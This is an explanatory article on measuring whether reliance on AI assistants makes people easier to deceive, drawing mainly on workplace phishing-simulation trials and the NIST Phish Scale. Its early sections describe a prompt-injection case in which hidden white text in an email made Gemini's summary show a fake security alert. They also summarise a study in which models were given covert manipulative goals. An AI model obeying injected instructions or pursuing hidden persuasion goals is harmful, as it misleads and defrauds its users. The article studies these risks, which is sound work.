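# Measuring whether AI assistants make their users easier to manipulate

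## What is the question, and how does a simulated phishing test work?

Phishing is a type of fraud in which an attacker poses as a bank, an employer or a colleague, usually by email, to get someone to click a link, reveal a password or make a payment. Many organisations test their own staff by sending harmless imitations and counting who falls for them. Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, define such a simulation as an authorised mock attack that evaluates whether staff recognise phishing. AI assistants are systems built on language models that answer questions, give advice or carry out tasks. They pose a related problem because people often act on what an assistant produces without checking it. The question is whether simulated phishing tests could also show if relying on an assistant makes people easier to deceive.

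Suppose a woman comes back from holiday and asks her AI assistant to summarise her inbox. Eleven of the twelve lines in the summary are accurate, but the other is a warning that someone has broken into her email account, with a support number to ring. No such warning is visible in any of the emails on her screen. She rings the number and reads out a security code to the man who answers.

The woman is invented, but researchers at the security group 0DIN demonstrated the trick on Google's Gemini, according to TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries*. They hid white text on a white background in an email, and the reader saw only the fake alert it produced in Gemini's summary. Neither Google nor 0DIN had seen a verified case of anyone using the trick against real users.

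Many people could now make her mistake. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). It also sells agents called Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user lets them access. In December 2026 it extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots and Meta's competing agent, Muse, can both access a user's emails, logins and calendar, as Parvez noted in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026). With such an agent, a false line in a summary can lead directly to a payment that the user approves and the agent makes.

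### By the assistant, through the assistant, or without it

The false line in the inbox summary could have more than one cause. Perhaps the assistant's maker sells a security subscription and has instructed the assistant to raise alarms freely. That would be deception by the assistant, which means it misleads its user because of its instructions, its maker's interests or its own training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested something similar in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The model was given a covert goal, such as winning people over to one side of a policy question, and some versions were also told to use manipulative techniques. The studies compared changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour with the changes in people who had only read information cards. The slant came from the model's instructions,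 not from tampering by an outsider.

If a stranger planted the line, as 0DIN's researchers did, this is deception through the assistant. The outsider misleads the user by corrupting what the assistant relies on. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory platform for studying these attacks and sorted them by what the attacker corrupts: the documents, emails and web pages the assistant takes in, its stored memory, or the tools it acts with. Only 8.6% of their 303 participants noticed that anything was wrong.

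Attackers most often reach an assistant through prompt injection. Google describes this as an attempt to draw an unintended or harmful response from an AI tool, and says an attacker can do it by sharing content that the user later includes in a request. A language model receives the user's request and the accompanying material as one continuous text, so it may follow an instruction in an email as though the user had written it, even if the user never sees that instruction.

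Li and colleagues argue that deception through an assistant differs in kind from phishing. In their view, people are suspicious of a stranger's email, but when they have chosen to give an assistant a job, they ask whether it is done rather than whether it is safe. The argument has some merit, but it overstates how wary people usually are of email. In the Italian hospital that Rizzoni and colleagues studied, 88% of the 1,645 staff who opened a fake message about overdue online training clicked the link, and they too seem to have been trying to get something done.

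A general loss of vigilance is a separate matter. Months after the holiday, the same woman gets a text message about an unpaid parcel fee, with no assistant involved. If she would once have spotted the fraud but now pays because she has lost the habit of asking who is writing to her, her own vigilance has declined. Measuring that decline means testing people on ordinary scams with the assistant switched off. The results could easily differ from those of a test with the assistant on, because someone might accept every false line in a summary and still be as wary as ever of messages from strangers. Preventing all prompt injection would not help a user who had stopped checking.

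### Manipulation, deception, reliance and susceptibility

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. The broader term matters because an assistant could manipulate someone using only true statements, for example by frightening them into a purchase.

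Akbulut and colleagues' definition of deception also requires that the false belief be caused deliberately. This is hard to apply to assistants because there is no settled way to establish what a language model intends. It is easier to classify a false statement by its cause. The statement counts as deception if it results from the assistant's instructions, its maker's interests, its training or an outsider's tampering, but not if the assistant misread a date. A test that observes only users cannot distinguish the two, because a person who accepts a wrong date unchecked behaves just like a person who accepts a lie.

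Reliance is the extent to which a person believes or acts on an assistant's output without checking it. It is different from how much they use the assistant. An accountant may work with an assistant all day and verify every figure, while someone else may ask it one question a month and act on the answer at once. Relying on an assistant can be reasonable. If 999 of every thousand lines in its summaries are right, checking every line against the original emails would take more time than the assistant saves. But the user can't tell from a summary which line is wrong. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust an automated system too much and scrutinise its output too little.

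Susceptibility is the probability that a given attempt deceives a person under given conditions. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital organisation. A fake notice about an Outlook password caught 1.8% of the employees who received it, while one about vacation policy caught 30.8%, so no single figure describes how susceptible these employees were.

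### Often deceived, or easier to deceive?

Two claims about assistants sound alike and need different evidence. One is that people using assistants are often deceived. This is a claim about a level, and a single percentage can support it. The other is that relying on an assistant makes people easier to deceive, which is a claim about cause and needs a comparison:

effect of reliance = P(deceived, relying on the assistant) − P(deceived, not relying on it)

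Both probabilities have to refer to the same attempt and to comparable people. Suppose 40 in 100 people who rely on an assistant act on a certain false warning. If 10 in 100 would have acted on it anyway, reliance has added 30 percentage points. If 40 would have, it has added nothing. If 60 would have, the assistant is protecting its users, perhaps by flagging scams. In Li and colleagues' laboratory study, 8.6% of people noticed the attacks. To help show whether reliance had an effect, that rate would have to be compared with the rate among similar people who did the same tasks while relying less on the assistant.

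Comparing heavy users of assistants with light users would not answer the question either. Heavy users may already be busier, younger or more trusting, and any of these could change how often they fall for a scam. *Don't take the bait* (2017), a guide to designing phishing simulations from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, recommends comparing groups that differ only in the factor being tested, such as length of service. This helps with differences the organisers thought of, but randomly assigning people to groups also balances other differences on average.

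Hidden text complicates the comparison. People who read their own mail never see white words on a white background, so the attack always fails without the assistant, and every success counts as an effect of the assistant when the two rates are subtracted. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the assistant has given attackers a new way to reach users. Testing whether it has also made users' judgement worse would require showing the same false warning to some people in a summary and to others in a plain email.

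### Running a phishing simulation

An organization approves a simulation before it starts. At UC San Diego Health, the security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work that Ho and colleagues describe. Employees knew that simulations took place, but not when, and had been assured that their results would not affect their employment. The dates are kept secret because, as Rizzoni and colleagues explain, forewarned staff would be more alert than usual. The Italian hospital left its top managers out of the test because they knew about it.

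Then the organisers choose a lure, the story meant to get the reader to act. The lures in the ten messages at UC San Diego Health included account problems, shared documents, a new dress code and a traffic violation. Microsoft's *Get started using Attack simulation training*, the manual for a widely sold simulation tool, distinguishes this story from the payload, the link or attachment that comes with it. In one common design, the link opens an imitation login page that asks for a username and password. The tool also uses past results across Microsoft's customers to predict what share of people will fall for each payload. That share can range from nobody to almost everyone depending on how convincing the fake is, so the choice of lure largely determines the result.

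The message next has to get past the organisation's own mail filter, which would normally block it. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* explains how administrators register the domain and the internet address that the fake messages will come from. The filter then lets those messages through, their links work when someone clicks, and a report from a suspicious recipient does not trigger a security investigation.

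This step can spoil the data. A low click rate can mean that staff were careful or that the messages never reached their inboxes. In each of two months at UC San Diego Health, wrong settings put nearly all of one group's messages in quarantine, and the researchers had to discard that group's results. In two of the early months, Microsoft's software followed some of the links, and the researchers removed these automated clicks by checking which network each click came from. At the Italian hospital, an antivirus upgrade sent 1,600 messages to the junk folder.

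UC San Diego Health sent each employee one simulated phishing message roughly once a month and randomly assigned the order of the lures. NPSA advises against sending the same message to many people who work close together, because their responses will depend on how many colleagues also got it.

The software then records who opened the message, clicked, typed in a password, deleted the message or reported it, depending on the product. The main result is usually the failure rate, the share of recipients who followed the message's instructions. The report rate is the share who alerted the organisation. The failure rate can be calculated from everyone who received the message or only those who opened it. The Italian hospital sent a crude, badly translated message to 2,656 people, of whom 957 opened it and 176 clicked, giving a failure rate of 7% of recipients or 18% of those who opened it. Rizzoni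 and colleagues add that the tracking software may undercount opened messages, though its count of clicks is accurate.

Clicking the link normally opens a page that reveals the test and explains how to recognise similar messages. This is called embedded training, and it is based on the idea that people learn best right after making a mistake. At the Italian hospital, the page listed eight pieces of advice, such as hovering over a link to read the real address before clicking. UC San Diego Health tried four kinds of training page and showed a fifth group of employees, chosen at random, only an ordinary "page not found" error.

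The organisation then repeats the test with new lures, typically every month or every few months. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. The 56% figure alone is no evidence for or against the training, because it doesn't compare trained employees with untrained ones. Across the ten lures, employees assigned to training failed on average 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw the error page and got no training.

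## What does simulated phishing training change?

The 1.7-point gap at UC San Diego Health is one of the few measurements of phishing training based on a large, randomly chosen untrained group. It is also much smaller than early research suggested. Other large trials have found no effect or a slightly harmful one, while a 12-month study from 2025 reported that training halved the failure rate. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. Measuring whether assistants change people's susceptibility involves the same problem.

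### The UC San Diego Health experiment

UC San Diego Health ran its eight monthly campaigns between January and October 2023, and Ho and colleagues analysed the results for 19,789 full-time employees. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 and kept them in the same group for all eight campaigns. The control group saw only the error page. The other four groups saw training pages that varied in two ways. The pages were either static, with tips to read, or interactive, with questions about an example email. They were also either generic or about the specific message the employee had just fallen for.

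Each group also contained four subgroups that received the lures in different orders. In any month, some trained and some untrained employees got the same lure, so the researchers could compare how the two groups responded to it.

Ho and colleagues found that the odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the training groups, after adjusting for the lure, the month, the order of messages and each person's earlier failures. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5% to 14%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the benefit varied by lure. A fake warning about a login account fooled 3.4% of the control group and 1.0% to 1.3% of the training groups, while a notice about vacation policy fooled 31.0% of the control group and 29.9% to 32.0% of the training groups. No kind of training did best on all ten lures. Failure rates for the weakest and strongest lures differed by 29 percentage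 points, about 17 times the average effect of training.

The 1.7-point difference may understate the effect of training on the people who saw it. In the median campaign, only about 10% of employees clicked, and only they could get a training page. By the end, 9,049 people, a little over half of those in the four training groups, had seen a page at least once, but the comparison includes everyone in those groups. This is called intention-to-treat analysis, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists it among the things that make a phishing trial interpretable. Without it, researchers would be comparing people who click on links with people in general.

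UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, wrongly describes the gap as one between employees who completed the training and those who did not, when few people completed any training.

### Most people closed the page

Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Between 37% and 51% lasted zero seconds, depending on the type of page, although script-blocking software may account for some of those. Employees reached the end and pressed the completion button in about 24% of sessions. The completion rate was highest for the generic static page, at 33%, and lowest for the generic interactive page, at 16%.

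Ho and colleagues think the reason is that people treat security as secondary to whatever they were trying to do when they clicked. Boredom with repeated training doesn't seem to explain it, since employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

People who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than people in the interactive groups who had not finished one. This is the most encouraging number in the study, but people decided for themselves whether to finish. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who complete a security exercise may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because people who completed a static page did no better than people who closed it. If carefulness fully explained the difference, those who completed the static page should have done better too.

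That argument is weaker than it looks, because finishing the interactive exercise may just be a better sign that someone was already careful. Employees could complete a static page by scrolling down and pressing a button, but they had to answer every question to complete an interactive one, and far fewer of those given the generic version did. Settling the matter would take a trial that got a random half of employees to finish the exercise.

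Among people who completed static training several times, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Selection could again explain some of this, since people have to fail repeatedly to get repeated training, although the researchers adjusted for the number of earlier failures.

Ho and colleagues looked separately at the security course that every employee must take once a year. Employees who had just taken it failed no less often than those who had taken it ten months before. For every extra 30 days since the course, the odds of failing fell by 0.2%, which is negligible. Earlier studies had found that scores on security quizzes rise after training and return to their old level within four or five months. If the course worked that way, the odds of failing should have risen with time.

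The annual course may still be useful. The study compared recent training with older training and had no untrained group, so the results would look the same if the course had taught everyone something they never forgot.

### Trials at other companies

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, got a more surprising result at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of these employees saw a training page if they took the bait, for example by entering a password on the fake site. The other half got no training.

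The trained half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the untrained half, and took the final dangerous step 2,730 times, against 2,155. Each half received roughly 59,000 emails, for click rates of about 6.1% and 5.2%. On average, training was harmful in this company's trial and helpful in the one at UC San Diego Health, but the effect in both was within two percentage points of zero.

A false sense of security may explain why training would make people more likely to click. Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees and got 151 complete answers. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page meant that the IT department had just stopped a real attack. This explanation is plausible, but a few dozen survey answers can't establish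 it.

The same trial tested a simple alternative to training, a short warning above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious. One third of the employees saw these warnings and another third saw none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times and the group with short warnings 1,427 times, a drop of nearly two thirds. Some of that drop may be artificial, because the company put its new warnings only on the simulated emails, and employees could have learned that a warning meant a test. Still, a drop this big shows that simulated phishing can detect a large effect, so the small effects it found for training are not just the result of an insensitive method.

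Researchers had reasons to doubt the training page much earlier. In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent three rounds of fake emails to 1,359 employees and tried four training pages, each framed differently. The framing had no significant effect on later clicks, and many people clicked either every link or none, whether or not they had been trained. Caputo's team could not tell whether the content would have helped, because employees had not read it. According to Vanderbilt University, some told the help desk they had closed the page because they worried it was part of the attack.

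If people don't read the training page, any benefit must come from something else. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tested whether a reminder could replace it. They sent 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company three fake phishing emails each over six weeks. One group saw the usual training page after entering their details on the fake site. Another got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. A control group got neither and wasn't told about failures.

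Among people who had failed at least once, 37% of the control group clicked on exactly two of the three phishing emails and 15% clicked on all three. With the training page those figures were 33% and 13%, which was not a significant improvement. With the warning email they were 27% and 7%. People who got the warning email clicked less than those who got the training page. The two groups entered details about equally often, and both did so less often than the control group.

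Lain and colleagues conclude that training works by reminding people of the threat, not by teaching them anything. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said they had learned nothing new from the material. The conclusion may well be right, but the email also threatened extra work and told the employee's boss. A plain note saying "you clicked on a test yesterday" might have had less effect. The numbers are also small, with one person in the training group entering details all three times, compared with ten in the control group.

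In the same study, delivering the training the next day worked about as well as delivering it immediately, and promising a box of chocolates for reporting phishing made no observable difference.

### Does it help to train people before the test?

Embedded training reaches only people who click, and most of them close the page. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, avoided both problems. They randomly assigned employees at an American financial technology company to three groups. One group watched mandatory training videos and took a quiz, another did the same and then practised on example emails, and the third had no training until the study was over. Within three months, each person received one simulated phishing email. The researchers rated the emails on the NIST Phish Scale, the US standards agency's measure of how hard a phishing email is to spot.

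Training did not reduce clicks. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained ones. The interactive exercises made no significant difference either.

The title makes a stronger claim than the data support. The company needed nearly all of its staff to complete their annual training, so only 462 of the 12,511 employees in the analysis were untrained. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for the effect of training, from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher. That range includes a benefit of 1.7 points, like the one at UC San Diego Health. Rozema and Davis also analysed only people who had completed the protocol, 89% of those they recruited, though the share was similar in every group.

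Training seemed to help more against hard lures than against easy ones, by nine or ten percentage points, and both estimates were statistically significant. But Rozema and Davis treat the idea that training's effect depends on difficulty as unsupported. If the hard lures were sent out evenly, only about 170 untrained people received one, so the pattern could be noise. The pattern would be worth checking, because hard lures matter most.

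In a 2026 trial reported in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues tried to make Norwegian hospital staff notice the conflict between knowing about phishing and clicking anyway. They put a short message about this conflict in some of the staff's questionnaires, then sent everyone a fake phishing email. Of the people who had seen the message, 44% clicked, compared with 65% of those who had not. But the groups had only 32 and 34 members, and the difference was not significant in the study's main statistical test, so the trial doesn't settle whether the message reduced clicking.

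### Why the results conflict

Early results for embedded training were good. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru and Sheng, 2008) reported that PhishGuru, which had taught people in the laboratory to spot phishing, also worked on employees of a Portuguese company. Ho and colleagues point out that this field study tracked how failure rates changed over time but had no true control group to show what would have happened without the training.

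Lures vary so much in how many people they fool that a change of lure can look like an effect of training. Suppose UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the vacation notice in January and the Outlook password notice in August. Its failure rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2%, a drop of 94%, even if nobody had learned anything. The reverse order would have made even excellent training look harmful.

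Laboratory studies usually have a comparison group, but their participants behave differently from employees at work because they have volunteered and set aside time for the training. In one early laboratory study that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on the training, while the median hospital employee spent 10 seconds or less on each of the four training pages.

Laboratory studies also tend to measure knowledge soon after the lesson. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), for example, 51 students took a 25-question multiple-choice quiz after either 30 minutes of study or no training. A quiz like this can show whether people have learned the warning signs, but not whether they will look for them when they are busy and a message seems to come from their manager. If Lain and colleagues are right that people fall for phishing through inattention,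 training can raise quiz scores and leave behaviour at work almost unchanged, so both sets of results could be correct.

Many of the older studies were also very small. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists one with 36 participants that found embedded training helpful and one with 101 that found no benefit from a training video. Studies this small are likely to produce conflicting results even when they are well designed.

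Workplace trials have the opposite weakness, since they can understate the benefit of training. Ho and colleagues compared people who worked for the same organisation, and some of them presumably shared an office. If a trained nurse warns an untrained one about this month's fake email, training has worked, but the gap between their groups shrinks. For this reason, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends assigning whole teams or departments to each condition. The large trials assigned individuals, so warnings between colleagues could have hidden a benefit of a percentage point or two, though probably not a halving of the failure rate.

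### The case for training

In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney (2026) describe the value of simulation training as hotly debated and ask three experts why many programmes fail to change behaviour. Defenders can fairly say that the trials that count against this training tested weak versions of it. Both UC San Diego Health and Lain and colleagues' first company let employees close the training page, but a company could require them to finish it.

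*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports on a programme with mandatory training. Over 12 months, 20 companies under one European owner sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to regular work. In January, before the mandatory training began, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. In August the figure was 2.8%, and in the last quarter it averaged 4.2%.

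But every employee was in the programme, so the study had no untrained control group and could only compare the start of the year with the end. The lures changed too. The 31 templates had success rates from 0% to 36%, and no employee got the same one twice. August was the low point partly because so many people were on holiday and ignored their email. Some of the fall may be due to training, but the study can't measure how much.

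Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70% of employees who failed once did not fail again. They describe this as the course making employees 70% less likely to fail again, but the figure doesn't show how many would have failed again without the course. In Lain and colleagues' first trial, which gives a rough comparison, 69% of the people who clicked at least once never clicked a second time, and half of all participants were in the untrained group. Most people who fall for one fake email don't fall for another in the next few, with or without training.

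The results for new staff are better evidence for defenders of the training. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. They had already passed an introductory course, so experience of the simulations may have protected their colleagues. But new employees may also have been easier to fool because people in their first month don't know what a normal message from the personnel department looks like.

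Other evidence gives little reason to think that making training compulsory would make it effective. The training in Rozema and Davis's study was mandatory. In the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, requiring training for people who had failed twice did not significantly improve their results. Neither study tested exactly what Tóth and colleagues did, so a randomised trial of compulsory training after every failure would be useful.

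The defenders' strongest argument is that these trials tested only part of the programme. At UC San Diego Health, employees in the control group missed only the training page. They still took the annual course, knew that the organisation sent fake phishing emails and received one every month. If knowing about the tests makes everyone more careful, both groups benefit, and comparing them won't reveal that effect. None of these trials compared an organisation that runs simulations with a similar one that doesn't, so they can't rule out that simulations as a whole do some good.

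But if that defence is right and the benefit comes from knowing that tests happen, organisations could drop the training pages and perhaps send fewer tests, which would also cause less resentment. Failure rates also remain high enough for an attacker, who may need only one employee to click. Hundreds of people at UC San Diego Health avoided seven fake emails and fell for the eighth. Ho and colleagues would rather organisations spent the money on technical protection, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

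Organisations that want to know whether their training programme works will usually have only their simulation records. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, warn that standard analyses of those records can be seriously misleading, partly because it is hard to tell whether people who click repeatedly have formed a habit or differ from others in some lasting way.

### Reporting, and how fast it happens

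An employee who reports a phishing email can protect colleagues who haven't opened it yet, because the security team can then block the sender or remove the message. Failure rates don't measure this. If 10% of people click in each of two organisations, the one where somebody reports the email within five minutes is in less danger than the one where nobody does.

Lain and colleagues' first trial gives the best evidence that staff can help detect phishing by reporting suspicious emails. The company added a reporting button to its email program, and 4,260 of the 14,733 participants used it at least once over 15 months. Reporting did not decline over that period. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, and between 30% and 40% within half an hour. About 68% of reports were correct, and after an automatic filter had handled the easy ones, the IT department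 had to check only one or two emails a day. Employees also reported real attacks, and their reports in the last five months would have exposed 252 large phishing campaigns.

These results support having a reporting button. They don't show that training makes people use it, since every participant had the button and the researchers didn't compare reporting by trained and untrained employees. The researchers found more reporting among people who received confirmation that they had caught a phishing email. But only people who had already reported a malicious or simulated email could get that confirmation, while the comparison group included people who had reported only harmless ones. The difference could partly reflect who was already good at spotting phishing.

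In an earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis announced that interactive training had increased reporting of phishing emails by 37% over the control group. In their full study, the increase was much smaller, from 8.9% of employees to 9.9%, and not statistically significant. Training did not make reports significantly faster either. For about half of the lures, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it, but this was no more common among people who had done the interactive exercises. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, because UC San Diego Health staff had several ways to report emails.

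Training may make people report phishing faster, but no large trial has yet shown this. Reporting speed is still worth recording because people can realize their mistake after clicking. In Lain and colleagues' first trial, 6% of the untrained employees who had entered a password or taken some other dangerous step reported the email immediately afterwards. They had noticed the problem on their own, in time for the company to act, yet they count toward the failure rate the same as people who never noticed.

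## What do click rates measure?

The percentage of employees who click on a simulated phishing email depends partly on the employees, but also on the lure, when it reaches them, and the software that delivers it and records their responses. A change in the lure, timing or software can change the click rate even if employees' ability to recognise phishing stays the same.

Click rates depend on when a test is sent, because people read email in the middle of other work. Jinglu Jiang, who studied this, told Binghamton University that phishing detection "can sometimes plummet under multitasking", and that messages threatening a loss are then the hardest to detect. If an organisation sends one test in a quiet week and the next just before a deadline, its failure rate may rise for that reason alone.

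### Clicks that nobody made

Security software often opens the links in an email to check where they lead, and the simulation tool may record this as a click by the recipient. Rozema and Davis name mail gateways, antivirus programs and browser extensions as possible sources of such false clicks. The tool can also undercount reports, because it misses people who phone the help desk about a suspicious message.

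At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues removed the clicks made by Microsoft's link scanner but still counted employees' own clicks on the same links.

The messages that the mail filter quarantined in that study could have distorted the results more, because in both affected months they were meant for one of the untrained control group's four cohorts. Suppose the true failure rate was 10% in every cohort. Counting people who got no message as having passed would have lowered the control group's rate to about 7.5%. That false drop of 2.5 points is larger than the 1.7-point benefit the study found from training, so it would have made training look harmful. An organisation that reads only the summary figures might not notice such a mistake.

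False clicks matter less in a randomised comparison, because the software scans the mail of both trained and untrained employees. If it adds about three percentage points to both click rates, the difference between them hardly changes. But if the company changed its scanner between last year and this year, false clicks can distort a comparison of the two years.

### How hard was the lure?

The lures at UC San Diego Health fooled between 1.8% and 30.8% of recipients, so a click rate means little without a measure of how convincing the message was. The NIST Phish Scale is one such measure, and the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to apply it.

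The rater begins by counting cues, which are features that might reveal that the message is phishing or tempt someone to click. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, link text that hides the real address, missing logos, generic greetings and time pressure. Every instance counts, so five language mistakes add five to the total. Messages with fewer cues are harder to detect. A message with 1 to 8 cues has "few", one with 9 to 14 has "some" and one with 15 or more has "many".

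Next, the rater judges how well the story fits the people who will receive it, which NIST calls premise alignment. The score rises if the message imitates a real workplace process, is relevant to the recipients' jobs, fits current events, or seems risky to ignore. It falls if the recipients have had earlier training or warnings about this kind of message. The rater gives each of these five elements an even number from 0 to 8.

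premise alignment = process + relevance + events + risk of ignoring it − training

The result lies between −8 and 32. A score of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The rater then reads the difficulty off a table:

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
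| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose a fake notice tells hospital staff that the vacation rules have changed. It has two grammar mistakes, a disguised link, a deadline, no contact details for the sender and the look of a routine personnel message. These six cues count as few. If the rater gives the notice 6 for process, 6 for relevance, 4 for timing and 2 for the risk of ignoring it, then subtracts 2 for training, the alignment score is 16, which is medium. With few cues and medium alignment, the notice is rated very difficult to detect.

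Rozema and Davis tested the scale at their financial technology company, where security staff rated 19 message templates before sending them out. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy messages, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones, so the scale put the three groups in the right order. The ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, but this is weak evidence against the scale. Most people don't click on any given lure, so even a perfect rating of the email would be little help in predicting which individuals will. The small difference between categories is a better reason for doubt. The hard messages drew only about twice as many clicks as the easy ones, while at UC San Diego Health the strongest lure drew 17 times as many as the weakest, so the three categories probably leave large differences between lures unmeasured.

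Some cues also make a phishing message more persuasive. Time pressure, for example, adds to the cue count, so the scale rates the message as easier to spot, but attackers use it because it gets people to act. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the message. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 of them suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking. This is consistent with counting all cues equally, as the scale does, but it doesn't show that the number of cues matters.

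The training element causes a problem when the rating is used to evaluate a training programme. If the hospital warned its staff about fake vacation notices, the rater might raise the training score from 2 to 8. The alignment score would then fall from 16 to 10, and the same email would be rated only moderately difficult. Including training in the rating makes sense for predicting clicks, but an organisation that wants to know whether its training worked has to leave it out. Otherwise, the organisation will adjust away the effect it is trying to measure.

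An organisation can also choose lures that produce the click rate it wants. Rozema and Davis point out that a company with a target click rate of around 2% may be able to reach it by sending easy lures that look nothing like a sophisticated attack. They also doubt whether the scale will stay useful now that attackers can write fluent messages with AI. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports a field experiment with 7,741 participants in which personalised AI-written phishing got 2.4 times the click rate of generic phishing, for about $0.03 an email. Such messages would tend to have few cues and fit the recipient closely. If most attacks are rated "very difficult", the scale can no longer distinguish between them.

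### Why the number who have ever clicked keeps rising

At UC San Diego Health, the share of employees who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after one month to 56% after eight. Ho and colleagues rightly conclude that an attacker with enough time could fool a large part of an organisation. But the rise is not evidence that employees were becoming more gullible, because anyone who fails once stays in the count, so the share cannot fall.

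Suppose every employee has the same 10% chance of failing each month and never gets better or worse. The chance of passing all eight tests is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 43%. The share who fail at least once is therefore:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57

So 57% would have failed by the eighth month even though nobody had changed, and about 19% would have failed twice or more by chance. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, describe repeat clickers as a disproportionate risk to their organisations. That may be true of the group, but many people who have failed twice will be no more careless than their colleagues.

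Real employees do differ in how likely they are to fall for a lure, though. By a rough calculation from the San Diego figures, if everyone had been equally likely to fall for a given lure, about 65% would have failed at least once and about 1% four or more times. The actual figures were 56% and 3.5%, so failures were concentrated in fewer people than chance would produce.

### Does one click lead to another?

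Failures could be concentrated because some people are always easier to fool, or because failing once makes a person more likely to fail again. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using records from a large research university. Between June 2016 and February 2020, the university sent 192,840 simulated phishing emails to 19,341 faculty and staff in 17 campaigns. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the messages. Of those who clicked on one message, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked.

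Comparing each person only with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but it also makes clicking seem to reduce later clicking even when it has no effect. Imagine someone who clicks on two out of ten messages in a random order. After any one click, only one click remains among the other nine messages, so the chance that the next message gets it is 11%. After a message they ignored, two clicks remain among the other nine, so the chance is 22%. When the researchers tried this method, clicking appeared to reduce the chance of another click by 8.8 percentage points, a result they reject as a statistical artefact.

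They used two other adjustments instead. One accounts for lasting differences between people by controlling for whether they clicked on their first test (a rough sign of how easy they were to fool at the start), their department, their job status, the number of tests they received, and the mix of lures and training pages. The model also lets people differ in their underlying tendency to click in ways these factors don't capture.

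The other adjustment accounts for people's changing records. Someone's past clicks and reports affect both their current response and their next one, and the clicks also determined how much training they had seen. The researchers estimated how likely each response was given the person's record so far, then gave more weight to unlikely responses, such as a click by someone who had always been careful, and less to likely ones. In the reweighted data, clickers and non-clickers have similar records, so their records can no longer explain why they behave differently on the next test.

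With neither adjustment, a click raised the estimated chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. Adjusting only for people's records reduced this to 9.8 points, and adjusting only for lasting differences reduced it to 1.4. With both adjustments, the estimate was 7.1 points.

Adding a second adjustment raises the figure from 1.4 to 7.1 points, which seems odd. The standard software that allows for each person's hidden tendency can't handle the weights, so the combined model relies on the measured facts about people instead. Any lasting difference between people that those facts miss still counts as an effect of clicking. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 1.4 points as a cautious lower limit and 7.1 as an upper limit.

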